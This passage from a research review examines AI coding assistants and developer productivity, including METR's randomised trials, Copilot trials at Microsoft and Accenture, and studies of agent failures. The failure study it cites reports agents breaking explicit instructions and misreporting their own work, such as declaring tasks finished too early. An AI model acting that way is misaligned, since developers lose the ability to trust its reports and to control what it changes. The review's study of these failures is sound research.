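This does not contradict Huang and colleagues as directly as it seems to, because the two studies use the term "vibe coding" differently. A developer who reads every line but types none counts as a vibe coder in SWE-chat and as a careful controller in the observations. In the logs, many developers do appear to supervise the agent. They corrected it, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. About 59% of the code that agents produced was committed, and developers chose not to keep most of the rest. The figure was 65% in the vibe-coding sessions, which could mean better code or less scrutiny. A security scanner flagged about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per committed line in those sessions as in code that people wrote themselves. This gives some reason to suspect less scrutiny, though the projects may have differed in other ways too.

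Programmers also use chat assistants for tasks other than writing code. The most common specific request was to explain existing code or behaviour, at 18% of prompts, compared with 12% that asked for new code. Counting accepted lines of code does not measure this use.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for the moments when developers objected. They combined an earlier release of SWE-chat with chat histories from another logging tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions. A language model extracted possible breakdowns, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them for lack of evidence. Two experts read 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of them genuine. The model's labels matched the experts' agreed answer 96% of the time on whether the transcript showed a solution, but 64% of the time on how serious the damage was.

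The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes and misread what the developer wanted in 27%. It had written faulty code in only 18%. In 23% it misreported its own work, for example by declaring it finished too early, so an agent's report can't replace checking the work. In about nine in ten episodes, the developer lost effort and trust but suffered no lasting damage. The transcript showed a solution in only 9% of episodes, and in 91% of those the developer had to spell out the correction. The study can't count mistakes that developers silently fixed or never noticed. Breakdowns became less frequent over time, but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them.

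### What carries over from autocomplete

In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the 12 states Mozannar and colleagues designed for code completion in 2022 transferred poorly to conversations, so they built a new set. Three researchers labelled 300 messages together, then revised the categories over further rounds, making nine, five, one and finally no changes. The team then used a language model to label about 75,000 messages from 899 developers who used Cursor or Copilot, mostly on personal projects.

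Some early findings still hold after this change. Developers still rarely describe the whole task in one go. In the 2022 recordings they reworded a comment until Copilot produced something usable, and accepted a suggestion in 81% of such attempts. In the chats they gave further instructions as they saw what the assistant had built. Developers also still spend much of their time checking. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), a study of programmers who use software that reads the screen aloud, reviewing the assistant's responses took about 12 of 44 minutes, longer than any other activity.

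The way developers check code has changed more. They can check one expected line at a glance, but not an agent's changes to several files. In the chats, developers often pasted an error message instead of diagnosing the fault, asked how the program behaved instead of reading it, and had the assistant test its own work. Complaints about long suggestions that interrupt typing matter less when the developer types little code. Waiting for suggestions took 4.2% of the session in 2022, whereas an agent can work for many minutes, long enough for the developer to start something else.

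### Several agents at once

In *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents in parallel and watched them demonstrate their set-ups. The developers said they had started doing this to fill the time spent waiting. Eight of them usually ran three sessions, and the group estimated that 45% of its coding time went on parallel work. These figures describe enthusiasts, all from the researchers' own organisation and half of them research interns.

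A simple calculation suggests why the number is so low. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that some developers' agents ran for 15 to 25 minutes at a time. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and the developer needs 10 minutes to brief it and check the result, three agents fill the developer's time, and a fourth would sit idle. If the agents needed only 10 minutes, two would be enough. Either way the developer finishes six tasks an hour, because each task takes 10 minutes of human work. Faster agents therefore reduce the number a developer can keep busy, but they raise output only if the human work per task also shrinks.

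The developers also described extra effort and delays that the calculation leaves out. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not change the same code. One misjudged the division, and reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Seven kept notes on what each agent had done, because they forgot what they had asked for. Several found that an agent had been waiting for an answer while they were busy with another.

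Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans the division of work and shows which agent needs attention. In an experiment, 16 people each spent up to 20 minutes on one small project with the tool and up to 20 on another without it, using agents both times. With the tool they completed 63% more tasks per minute and, at their busiest, ran about one more agent at once. They did not feel significantly more in control of the agents. The experiment did not require anyone to review or merge the code, so the gain could be much smaller in work that requires this.

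## Randomised trials on developers' own tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports METR's randomised trial of early 2025. Developers brought issues from their everyday work on projects they helped to maintain, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. *Vibe Coding* calls it the first independent randomised trial among the studies it reviews.

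### Sixteen maintainers and 246 issues

METR recruited developers by writing to active contributors to popular GitHub projects and advertising in online programming communities. Fifty-one people filled in its survey, and the results include 16. METR excluded two developers whose projects stopped development and one who repeatedly used AI on issues where the rules forbade it. The 16 had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits each. Their projects included scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, a Haskell compiler. On average the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

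Each developer listed issues they wanted to do anyway, and METR asked them to split long ones into pieces of two hours or less. The developer forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for that issue. When it was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete, but could still search the web.

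One issue was a bug in a stdlib-js function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function treated the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer predicted that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the issue to the no-AI condition, and the fix took 24 minutes, with no further work after review.

Developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, both before opening the pull request and after a colleague had reviewed it. The reported times included work on the reviewer's requests but not time spent waiting for the review. They therefore cover most of the work needed to get a change accepted, which the laboratory experiments on speed mostly left out.

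Developers in METR's trial listed their issues before each one was randomly assigned to a group, which protects the result in two ways. They couldn't pick easy issues for the AI group, because they didn't know which group an issue would join. They also couldn't inflate their output by splitting work into more pull requests. Suppose a developer would normally fix the time-zone bug from the booking service in one pull request, but splits the fix into three when using an assistant. A study that counts pull requests would report three times the output, whereas METR's trial would still treat the fix as one issue and measure only the time it took.

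The scope of an issue can still grow after it is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, because few descriptions specify exactly how much to do. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, though this difference could be due to chance. But developers who felt that AI had widened the scope of their issues lost less time than the others, so bigger solutions probably don't explain the slowdown.

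### From recorded times to a percentage

METR expressed the effect of AI as the change in time, calculated from averages:

**S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1**

Here E stands for the expected, or average, value.

Before any adjustment, issues in the AI group took 34% longer on average than those in the other group. But by chance, the AI group had slightly bigger issues. Developers had forecast that, without AI, issues would take an average of 116 minutes in the AI group and 106 in the other. If actual times rise in proportion to the forecasts, that difference alone would make the AI issues take about 9% longer. Adjusting for it leaves an increase of roughly 23% (1.34 / 1.09).

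METR made the correction with a regression, a calculation that finds the formula that best fits all 246 issues at once:

**log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error**

AI is 1 for issues where AI was allowed, as decided by a coin flip, and 0 for the rest. The error is whatever the formula doesn't predict for a particular issue. β compares issues that have the same forecast but differ in whether AI was allowed. Logarithms turn proportions into differences, so a 20-minute fix that takes 24 minutes counts the same as a five-hour feature that takes six. Converting β back to a proportion gives S = e^β − 1.

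The published result corresponds to a β of about 0.175. Since e^0.175 is about 1.19, issues took 19% longer with AI allowed. The 95% confidence interval for β is about 0.02 to 0.33, or 2% to 39% longer.

The forecasts also make the estimate more precise. Most of the variation in working time comes from the size of the issue, and the forecasts correlated fairly well with actual times, at about 0.6. Using them in the regression to account for size leaves less random variation to obscure the effect of AI. This adjustment does not bias the result because the developers made their forecasts before METR randomised the issues.

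The conversion from β to S is exact only if AI doesn't change how widely times scatter around the formula's prediction. If AI saves hours on a few issues and nothing on the rest, the regression and the simple ratio of averages can give quite different results.

### A slowdown that nobody in machine learning predicted

Before the tasks were randomised, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24% on average. After the study, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. METR also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and paid them more for more accurate predictions of the result. On average, the economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%. The most pessimistic economist predicted an 82% increase, but none of the machine learning experts expected a slowdown.

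The developers overestimated how much time AI would save on all the issues, but they could tell which ones suited it. AI didn't slow them down on issues where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time. On the rest, they lost more time the less they had expected to save. Their ability to pick out suitable issues later caused problems for METR's second trial.

### What the developers were doing

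To see how developers spent their time, METR paid people to label 143 hours of the recordings, 29% of all hours worked. The labels divided each video into 27 kinds of activity, accurate to about ten seconds. METR then excluded recordings with video faults, forbidden use of AI, or a length that differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported, which left 84 hours from 74 issues.

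With AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. On an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that comes to about 15 minutes. They also spent more of their time writing prompts, and somewhat more with nothing happening on the screen. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, Ruby admits to often opening social media while a prompt ran and staying there well after it had finished, though much less during the trial. The labelled screen recordings don't establish which of these activities caused the slowdown. METR had shorter recordings labelled first, so the percentages may not hold for long issues.

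METR also checked a list of possible causes against the recordings, interviews, surveys and subsets of the data. The revised version of *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* lists 21, one more than the first version. METR found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten.

Over-optimism, the first of the five, explains why developers kept using AI even though it slowed them down. They were free to stop, but had no reason to because they believed it was saving them 20% of their time.

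The other four concern how well the tools suited the work. The tools slowed developers more on familiar kinds of issue than on unfamiliar ones. One developer, using a feature of the version control system Git for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. The projects were large, and some developers reported that the assistant changed unrelated parts of the code. Its suggestions were often unusable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of what Cursor generated, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. The assistant also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it.

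Developers who know a codebase well need less time to write code by hand, and unreliable model output takes longer to check and repair. Both make a net loss of time more likely. METR warns that its evidence for any single cause is only suggestive, because dividing 246 issues into subsets leaves very few in each.

Ease is one of the ten unclear causes. Some developers found work with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have accepted slower work because it was more comfortable, or they may have believed that they were faster.

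### Objections and METR's replies

The sample is small, with 16 developers who each worked both with AI and without it. METR randomised issues, not people, so for these developers the comparison between 136 issues with AI and 110 without it is fair. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to calling the study a randomised controlled trial because it has no control group, and he thinks the error bars are made up.

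Recht's criticism is stronger when the result is applied to developers outside the study. The 16 participants were volunteers, not a random sample of developers, and their contributions ranged from two issues to 28. METR recalculated the interval in ways that allow for similarities between one person's issues, and most of them gave about the same result. One method gave a somewhat wider interval. It repeatedly draws 16 developers from the original group, with repeats allowed, and then draws issues from each. The published interval starts at only 2%, so a slightly wider one could include zero.

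The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that the developers' forecast was wrong than that the tools slowed them down. The interval would have to widen a great deal for its lower end to move from 2% more time to the forecast 24% less.

**Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before the trial.** The entrepreneur Emmett Shear, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post on the trial, argued that using these tools well takes long practice. METR replied that developers with and without earlier Cursor experience were slowed by about the same amount, and that excluding each developer's first eight issues with AI allowed changed the result little. A commenter on the post, who had advised METR on the statistics, added that by the end 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor.

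Only two developers in the study had more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, which is too few to settle the question either way. METR at first knew of only one, who had taken roughly 25% less time with AI, and this seemed to support Shear. After publication, the second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had really had more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and with both in the group the saving fell to about zero.

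Another commenter raised an objection that METR's checks don't address. Part of learning to use an assistant is preparing the project for it, for example by writing down the project's conventions in a file that the assistant reads. Developers who were being timed on each issue had little reason to spend an afternoon on that, even if it would have helped them over the following year.

The developers timed themselves. For the issues with usable recordings, METR also calculated the slowdown from the length of the videos. It was 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports on the same issues.

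A reader of *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a post on LessWrong, blamed the slowdown on hourly pay, arguing that it gave developers no reason to hurry and made it tempting to let the AI run. METR had chosen hourly pay because a bonus for each finished issue might have led people to split their issues or lower their standards. Developers were paid by the hour with and without AI, so the pay distorts the comparison only if it made them dawdle more when they had an AI to wait for. The recordings show extra idle time with AI, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't show that the pay was responsible.

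METR tested several other choices by changing them and recalculating the effect:

| What METR changed | Effect of allowing AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing (main estimate) | 19% longer |
| Left out 25 early issues that it had randomised by another method | 20% longer |
| Kept only developers who finished every issue they had committed to | 21% longer |
| Kept only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% longer |
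| Assumed extreme review times for 27 issues that nobody had reviewed yet | 14% to 23% longer |

These rows agree, so the result doesn't depend on one questionable decision. It could still be due to chance, because the rows are based on mostly the same issues.

**The projects were unusually demanding.** METR agrees that the developers and projects don't represent most software development, and says its results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Developers who have spent five years on a mature project with strict reviewers are among the hardest to help. But the setting may have favoured AI in one respect, because the models had probably seen these public projects in training, as a reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out. That isn't true of a company's private code.

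### The second trial

Becker and Rush, who led the first trial, started another in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. By then many open-source developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. As before, the developers listed their tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

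| Trial and group | Developers | Effect of allowing AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% longer |

The returning developers went from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up, by a factor of about 1.2. *Vibe Coding* mistakenly reports that the estimate for this group stayed essentially unchanged. But both intervals in the second trial include zero, and the first and third rows of the table describe different people. Only ten of the original 16 developers returned, so part of the change between the first two rows may come from who agreed to return.

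The estimate for the new developers is closer to zero, which is puzzling because some of them worked on smaller and younger projects, where savings should be larger if the explanations for the first slowdown are right. The difference could be due to chance, as the intervals for the two groups overlap almost completely.

METR (2026) considers all of these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. It bases this mostly on participants' explanations of why they, or others, avoided working without AI.

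Recruiting had become harder because more developers refused to do half of their work without AI, even though METR would pay them for tasks of their own choosing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

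Some participants then failed to finish the tasks they had submitted when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. When a developer abandons a task because it is taking far longer by hand than expected, the trial loses a long completion time from the no-AI group, which makes AI look less useful. Including the forecast times in the regression can't correct this, because the forecasts were too low for these tasks.

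Agents also made task times harder to measure, because developers can do other things while an agent works. Suppose a task takes 50 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 20 minutes on instructions and checking, and the agent works alone for another 40 while the developer does something else. Depending on whether the developer reports 20 minutes or 60, the task took 60% less time or 20% more. Some participants told METR that they found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken. METR regards this as a smaller problem than the developers and tasks missing from its data.

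### How much withheld tasks can hide

Selection effects of this kind can be large even when tasks are assigned at random. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 9 hours each and the other three to 3 hours each. The ten tasks take 100 hours by hand and 7 × 9 + 3 × 3 = 72 hours with AI, which is 28% less time.

If the developer leaves the last three off the list to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the trial measures only the other seven, which take 70 hours by hand and 63 with AI, or 10% less. A trial of a thousand developers who all did this would produce a very narrow confidence interval around the same wrong figure.

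A regression on log times would be further off. It averages proportional changes instead of adding up hours, so it would give a time saving of about 35% for all ten tasks and 10% for the seven the developer submitted. The regression and the ratio of averages differ here because AI helps far more on some tasks than on others.

The same thing happens when developers decline to take part. If ten developers have the same amount of work, and the three keenest users save 50% while the other seven save 10%, the average saving is 22%. If the three keenest users refuse to take part, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

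The bias can arise only if developers can tell in advance which tasks AI will help with most. The first trial suggests that they can, since they lost the least time on tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's published data from the second trial and estimated that AI reduced time by 6% across all participants. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others.

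TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer in the data METR collected. The largest saving was 25%, far less than the tenfold gain that the developer with the 20-hour tasks described. A few large savings among many small ones would fit METR's account, in which the developers who gain most are the most likely to stay away. However, TFD's method pulls each person's estimate towards the average, which is sensible when people have contributed few tasks but makes extreme savings harder to detect.

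As a rough correction, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It also assumed that the missing tasks would gain more than the rest, to the degree that the 12% and 5% figures suggest, and that the missing developers would do as well as the best one in the data. This gave an estimated time saving of about 20%. TFD calls this a heuristic that deliberately leans towards large savings. For example, it tried several cut-offs and chose one hour, which produced a bigger difference. The analysis doesn't give confidence intervals, so the gap between 12% and 5% could be due to chance.

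The 6% also limits the total saving, however useful AI is on the missing work. Suppose a fifth of all the work, measured in hours by hand, never entered the trial. Even if AI did that fifth instantly, the rest would still take 94% of its usual time, so the total would be at least 0.8 × 0.94 = 75% of the time by hand, a saving of at most 25%. If half of the work was missing, the limit rises to 53%. For the developers to be three times as fast overall, at least 65% of the work would have to be missing. These limits shift if the 6% is too low or too high, but they show roughly how much selection can explain.

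METR thinks the bias is limited because selection affects a minority of developers and a minority of tasks. But a minority of tasks can contain most of the hours. If a developer has seven two-hour tasks and three 20-hour tasks, and withholds the three long ones, the trial misses 60 of 74 hours, or 81% of the work. Nobody has published how long the withheld tasks would have taken without AI, so the size of the bias is unknown.

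Some problems in the second trial may have exaggerated the benefit of AI rather than hidden it. Some developers told METR that they had begun to choose tasks that suit agents, so, as with the small charts in the earlier example, the time saved may overstate the value gained. Some also said that their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in the amount of documentation or the number of tests. If they wrote less of these with AI, part of the time saved came from doing a smaller job, but METR doesn't say which way the differences went.

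Based on the second trial, I think AI in late 2025 probably no longer slowed developers down much on tasks they were willing to do by hand, and may have saved them some time. The trial provides little evidence about the tasks they wouldn't do by hand, which were the ones they most wanted the tools for.

### Ways round the problem

METR published the second trial's results together with a list of six other ways to measure the effect, each of which gives something up.

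Its first idea is to keep the design but make the experiment shorter and more intense, perhaps with higher pay. People may accept two weeks without AI more readily than three months, though short trials leave little time to learn a new tool. The second is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This removes the temptation to withhold particular tasks. But developers who refuse to do half of their work without AI are unlikely to agree to do all of it that way, and the trial would need many more people.

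Researchers could also go back to giving everyone the same task, as in laboratory studies. This avoids the problem of withheld tasks, but the assigned task may not resemble real work. METR's pilot of November 2026 did this, with two AI models and nobody working without AI.

The other three options do not randomly compare assisted with unassisted work. METR can test what agents accomplish alone, which shows their abilities but not how much time they save a person working with them. It can study records of how developers use AI. One estimate it cites, that Claude Code wrote about 4% of GitHub commits in early 2026, measures adoption rather than speed. METR can also survey developers, preferably alongside studies of how they spend their time, although its own first trial is the best-known reason to distrust their answers.

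By early December 2026, no later trial that randomised developers' own tasks had published results. The most recent estimates from this design are therefore for the agents of late 2025, whose models are now several generations old.

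## Randomised access to assistants inside companies

METR had trouble finding developers who would do half of their tasks without AI. A company that is already introducing an assistant can run a trial more easily, because some staff will get the tool later than others anyway. It gives licences to a random part of its staff, makes the others wait a few months, and compares how much the two groups produce in the meantime. Developers don't have to time their tasks or choose which ones to submit, because the company's systems already record every commit and pull request.

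A study with "experiment" in its title may not have assigned the tool at random. For instance, the "field experiment" in *Generative AI and labour productivity* compares programmers at the Chinese technology company Ant Group who used a new assistant with similar programmers who did not.

### Three trials of Copilot

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three trials of Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool, at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials to decide whether and how widely to adopt Copilot, and later shared the data with the researchers.

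Microsoft emailed an offer of Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers in September 2022. It ended the trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the other half were asking for access. Accenture chose 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia, offered them a training session and asked their managers to encourage them. The manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers in random order over about six weeks, so it could compare invited and uninvited staff only briefly. Cui and colleagues removed some people, such as leavers and staff who weren't developers, which left 4,867 across the three companies.

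The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week, which the researchers treat as completed tasks. Combining the three trials, they estimated that using Copilot raised this number by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Going about two standard errors either side of the estimate gives the 95% confidence interval, which is 6% to 46%.

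| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Weekly pull requests per developer before the trial (group without the offer) | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Effect of using Copilot on pull requests | 27% more | 18% more | 54% more |
| Standard error (percentage points) | 13 | 19 | 43 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2% to 53% more | 19% fewer to 55% more | 30% fewer to 138% more |
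| Weight in the combined estimate | 64% | 30% | 6% |

Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant by itself. The combined estimate gives more weight to more precise trials, so the manufacturer's trial hardly affects it, despite including 62% of the developers. All three trials are imprecise for their size because weekly output varies so much. At Microsoft, developers completed no pull requests in 63% of the weeks recorded, while one developer completed 892 in one week.

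### Offers and actual use

Two weeks after Microsoft first emailed developers to offer them Copilot, only 8.5% had signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%. Across the three companies, 30% to 40% of developers never tried Copilot.

Comparing all developers who were offered Copilot with all those who weren't therefore understates its effect on the people who use it, but comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection effects the trial was meant to avoid. Researchers instead divide the effect of the offer by the difference in use between those who were offered Copilot and those who weren't.

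Suppose two groups of 1,000 developers would each complete 1,000 pull requests a week. The company offers an assistant to the first group, which then completes 1,040, or 4% more. The first group has 400 more people using the assistant than the second, a difference of 40 percentage points. If the offer affects output only by getting those 400 people to use the assistant, they produced all 40 extra pull requests. That is 0.1 each on top of an average of one, so the effect per user is 4% / 0.40 = 10%.

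The condition can fail. For example, Accenture's managers may have pressed their teams to produce more while promoting Copilot. If that pressure accounted for one of the four percentage points in the example, the assistant's effect would be 3% / 0.40 = 7.5% per user. When few people take up the offer, the division magnifies both such errors and chance differences.

In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers offered an assistant completed 3.9% more pull requests than the others, with a standard error of 3.8 points. Averaged over those weeks, the share using an assistant was only about 18 percentage points higher in the offered group, so the estimated effect per user was about 22%, with a standard error of 22 points. Combining this with Accenture's first 21 weeks gave an effect of 20% per user with a standard error of 14 points, which still isn't statistically significant.

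Cui and colleagues obtained the more precise 26% by continuing the comparison after the waiting group had received access. The group offered Copilot earlier was still more likely to have used it, by 75.6% to 64.0% at Microsoft in January 2024. The researchers gave more weight to periods when this difference was larger. The method uses more of the data, but it assumes that Copilot helps new users as much as those with a year's practice. If practice matters, the early group's head start also affects its output.

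Estimates of Copilot's effect change considerably depending on whether they use the random offer of access. When Cui and colleagues ignored the offer and compared how output changed among developers who had adopted Copilot and those who hadn't, they estimated a gain of 8% at Microsoft and 53% at Accenture. Their estimates using the random offer were 27% at Microsoft and 18% at Accenture.

The effect per user applies to people who tried Copilot because they were offered it, and it counts anyone who tried the tool as a user, even if they later gave it up. A manager deciding whether to buy licences may care more about the effect of the offer, which includes people who never use their licence. In the early weeks at Microsoft and Accenture, the estimated effect of the offer was 4.7% more pull requests, with a standard error of 3.6. As more people use Copilot, the effect of the offer should move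 closer to the effect per user.

### The missing trial and the late registration

Accenture had started an earlier trial in April 2023, then laid off 42% of the participants and abandoned it. Among the 204 developers who remained, Cui and colleagues estimated that Copilot users completed 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. This estimate is too uncertain to be very informative by itself, and the records of who was using Copilot are incomplete. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate from a 26% increase to a 21% increase.

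Nobody registered the three trials until October 2024, after they had ended (Peng, 2024, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*). Registering a trial beforehand commits researchers to particular outcomes, so they can't choose the most favourable ones later. Cui and colleagues do report their weaker results, including those from the abandoned trial, alongside the stronger ones. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, GitHub's parent company.

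### Newer and more senior staff

Cui and colleagues could compare developers by experience only at Microsoft. Developers with less than the median tenure, which was between two and four years, completed 39% more pull requests when they used Copilot, and the others completed 13% more. By job level, the estimates were 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior developers.

Neither difference is statistically significant, although the abstract of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, as published in *Management Science*, lists greater gains for less experienced developers among the findings. The effect of being offered Copilot differed more clearly, with 15% more pull requests from newer staff and 5% fewer from longer-serving staff, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Part of that gap arose because newer staff were more likely to try Copilot and to keep using it. The pattern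 also fits the calculation of when a suggestion saves time, since newer staff probably take longer to write code by hand.

### A three-week trial with diaries

*Dear Diary* reports a trial at a large software company, evidently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers worked. Developers new to Copilot were randomly assigned to use it for three weeks or to continue without it. They filled in a short diary each day.

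The company's records of code changes, pull requests and development time showed no statistically significant effect. But the trial was too small and too short to rule out a useful effect, with only 35 new users and 29 people without Copilot in the final sample. The diaries also described days with no coding because of meetings, holidays or time on call. The researchers recommend that future trials last six months to a year.

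About a quarter of the people with access never used Copilot, and a quarter of those without it used some AI tool anyway. The researchers excluded these people from the final sample, which weakens the randomisation. Somebody who never opened Copilot may have spent the three weeks in meetings, so excluding such people can leave a Copilot group that codes more than the one originally assigned. Cui and colleagues avoided this by keeping everybody and dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in use.

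Copilot users nevertheless liked AI coding tools more after the three weeks. Their average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and their agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly.

### What a pull request counts

Companies record pull requests automatically, so researchers can follow thousands of people for months without interrupting them or relying on their memory. Pull request counts also cover real work that a colleague has normally reviewed. Cui and colleagues argue that the scope of a pull request stays fairly stable within an organisation because teams have conventions about it.

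But an assistant could change those habits, and randomisation doesn't prevent this. If developers with Copilot did the same work as before but split it into pull requests that were 21% smaller, they would complete 26% more of them. As a rough check, commits rose by only 14% in the combined estimate, so each pull request contained about a tenth fewer commits. This is consistent with smaller pull requests, but the standard error for commits was 10 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Wordier code inflates line counts more directly, and it can also increase the number of pull requests if a team limits their length.

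A count of pull requests also gives a corrected typo the same weight as a feature that took a month, and it means different things at different companies. At Accenture, a pull request changes a client's working system and has to pass several stages of review, which helps explain why developers there completed so few.

Code review can also make the gap between the groups larger than the company's actual gain. If developers with Copilot open more pull requests, colleagues without it may spend more time reviewing them and less on their own code, which lowers their group's output. Microsoft randomised 1,130 of its developers by team, which reduces this problem because either everyone on a team was offered Copilot or no one was.

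Code quality can fall as output rises. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, and the other measures of quality did not change significantly. At Accenture, however, the number of builds (attempts to turn the code into a runnable program) rose by 92% per user, but the share that succeeded fell by 17%.

GitHub presented a randomised trial at Accenture more favourably, with 8.69% more pull requests and 84% more successful builds (DevClass, 2024). The number of successful builds can rise even if the success rate falls. For example, if developers went from 100 builds with a 51% success rate to 192 builds with a 42% success rate, their successful builds would rise from 51 to about 81, or by 59%. Developers may just be running more builds to test suggestions.

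A 26% increase in output may also be more than autocomplete can produce. *Dear Diary* cites a study in which developers spent about 21% of their time coding. If the time spent on other work grew in proportion to output, removing all of the coding time would raise output by only 1/0.79 − 1 = 27%. The estimate is easier to believe if much of the other work, such as regular meetings, takes the same time however many tasks developers finish. Copilot may also save time outside coding, and several diary writers used it in place of web searches. If neither applies, the true effect is probably towards the lower end of the interval.

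### Why METR's slowdown doesn't contradict this

The company trials tested autocomplete tools from 2022 and 2023, whose suggestions developers can easily ignore. The maintainers in METR's study, who took 19% longer with AI, mostly used newer tools that they had to prompt, wait for and check. They also knew their projects well. The Microsoft staff most like them are the longer-serving ones, whose estimated gain was small and uncertain.

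The two designs also measure different things, so both results could be right even for the same people using the same tool. Suppose a developer codes for 10 hours a week and finishes five two-hour tasks. With an assistant, each task takes 19% longer, or 2.38 hours, but the work is less tiring, so the developer codes for 15 hours and finishes 6.3 tasks a week, 26% more. METR's design would show a slowdown, and a count of pull requests would show a gain of the size that Cui and colleagues found. There is no direct evidence that this happened at the three companies, and the diary trial found no significant change in development time.

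### Trials with newer tools

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published results from a trial that gave agents to a randomly chosen group of its developers. Anthropic is running a randomised experiment with access to Claude Code, but the participants are social scientists.

The largest recent company trial tested newer models on set tasks rather than the staff's usual work. According to its registration, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), researchers at Stanford University randomised 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm and expected about 5,000 to attend. Some had no AI, some had Copilot with a small Claude model, and others could also use larger models. Each person had seven hours for 14 programming tasks based on one of the firm's applications, whose code had never been online. Hidden tests graded the results.

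Participants worked from precise specifications for half of the session, and for the other half had to work out the requirements from an interview with a non-programmer. The researchers expect AI to help less with the interviews. They also expect it to help people more if they have more experience, which is the opposite of the pattern at Microsoft.

The researchers removed tasks that the strongest model solved at its first attempt, which makes AI look less useful than it would on an ordinary mix of work. The firm also withdrew everybody's existing AI tools without warning, so people in the group without AI may have been out of practice at working without it, which would make AI look more useful. The trial ended on 8 August 2026, and its registry entry lists no results.

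## Activity records from GitHub and company systems

There are no company trials with agents, so most evidence about agents in everyday work comes from activity records. GitHub stores the date and author of every public commit and pull request, and companies keep similar logs of their private work. These records cover far more people than any trial, often over several years, and using them doesn't require anyone to give up a tool. But developers or their employers chose who used AI and when, so researchers have to estimate what the adopters would have done without it.

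### Comparing adopters with similar non-adopters

Suppose a group of developers makes 10 commits a week, starts using an agent in June and makes 16 a week by the autumn. A similar group that doesn't use it goes from 10 to 12 over the same months. Researchers subtract the second change from the first and credit the agent with four extra commits a week, or 40% of the starting level. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes, so it can work even if the adopters were more productive from the start.

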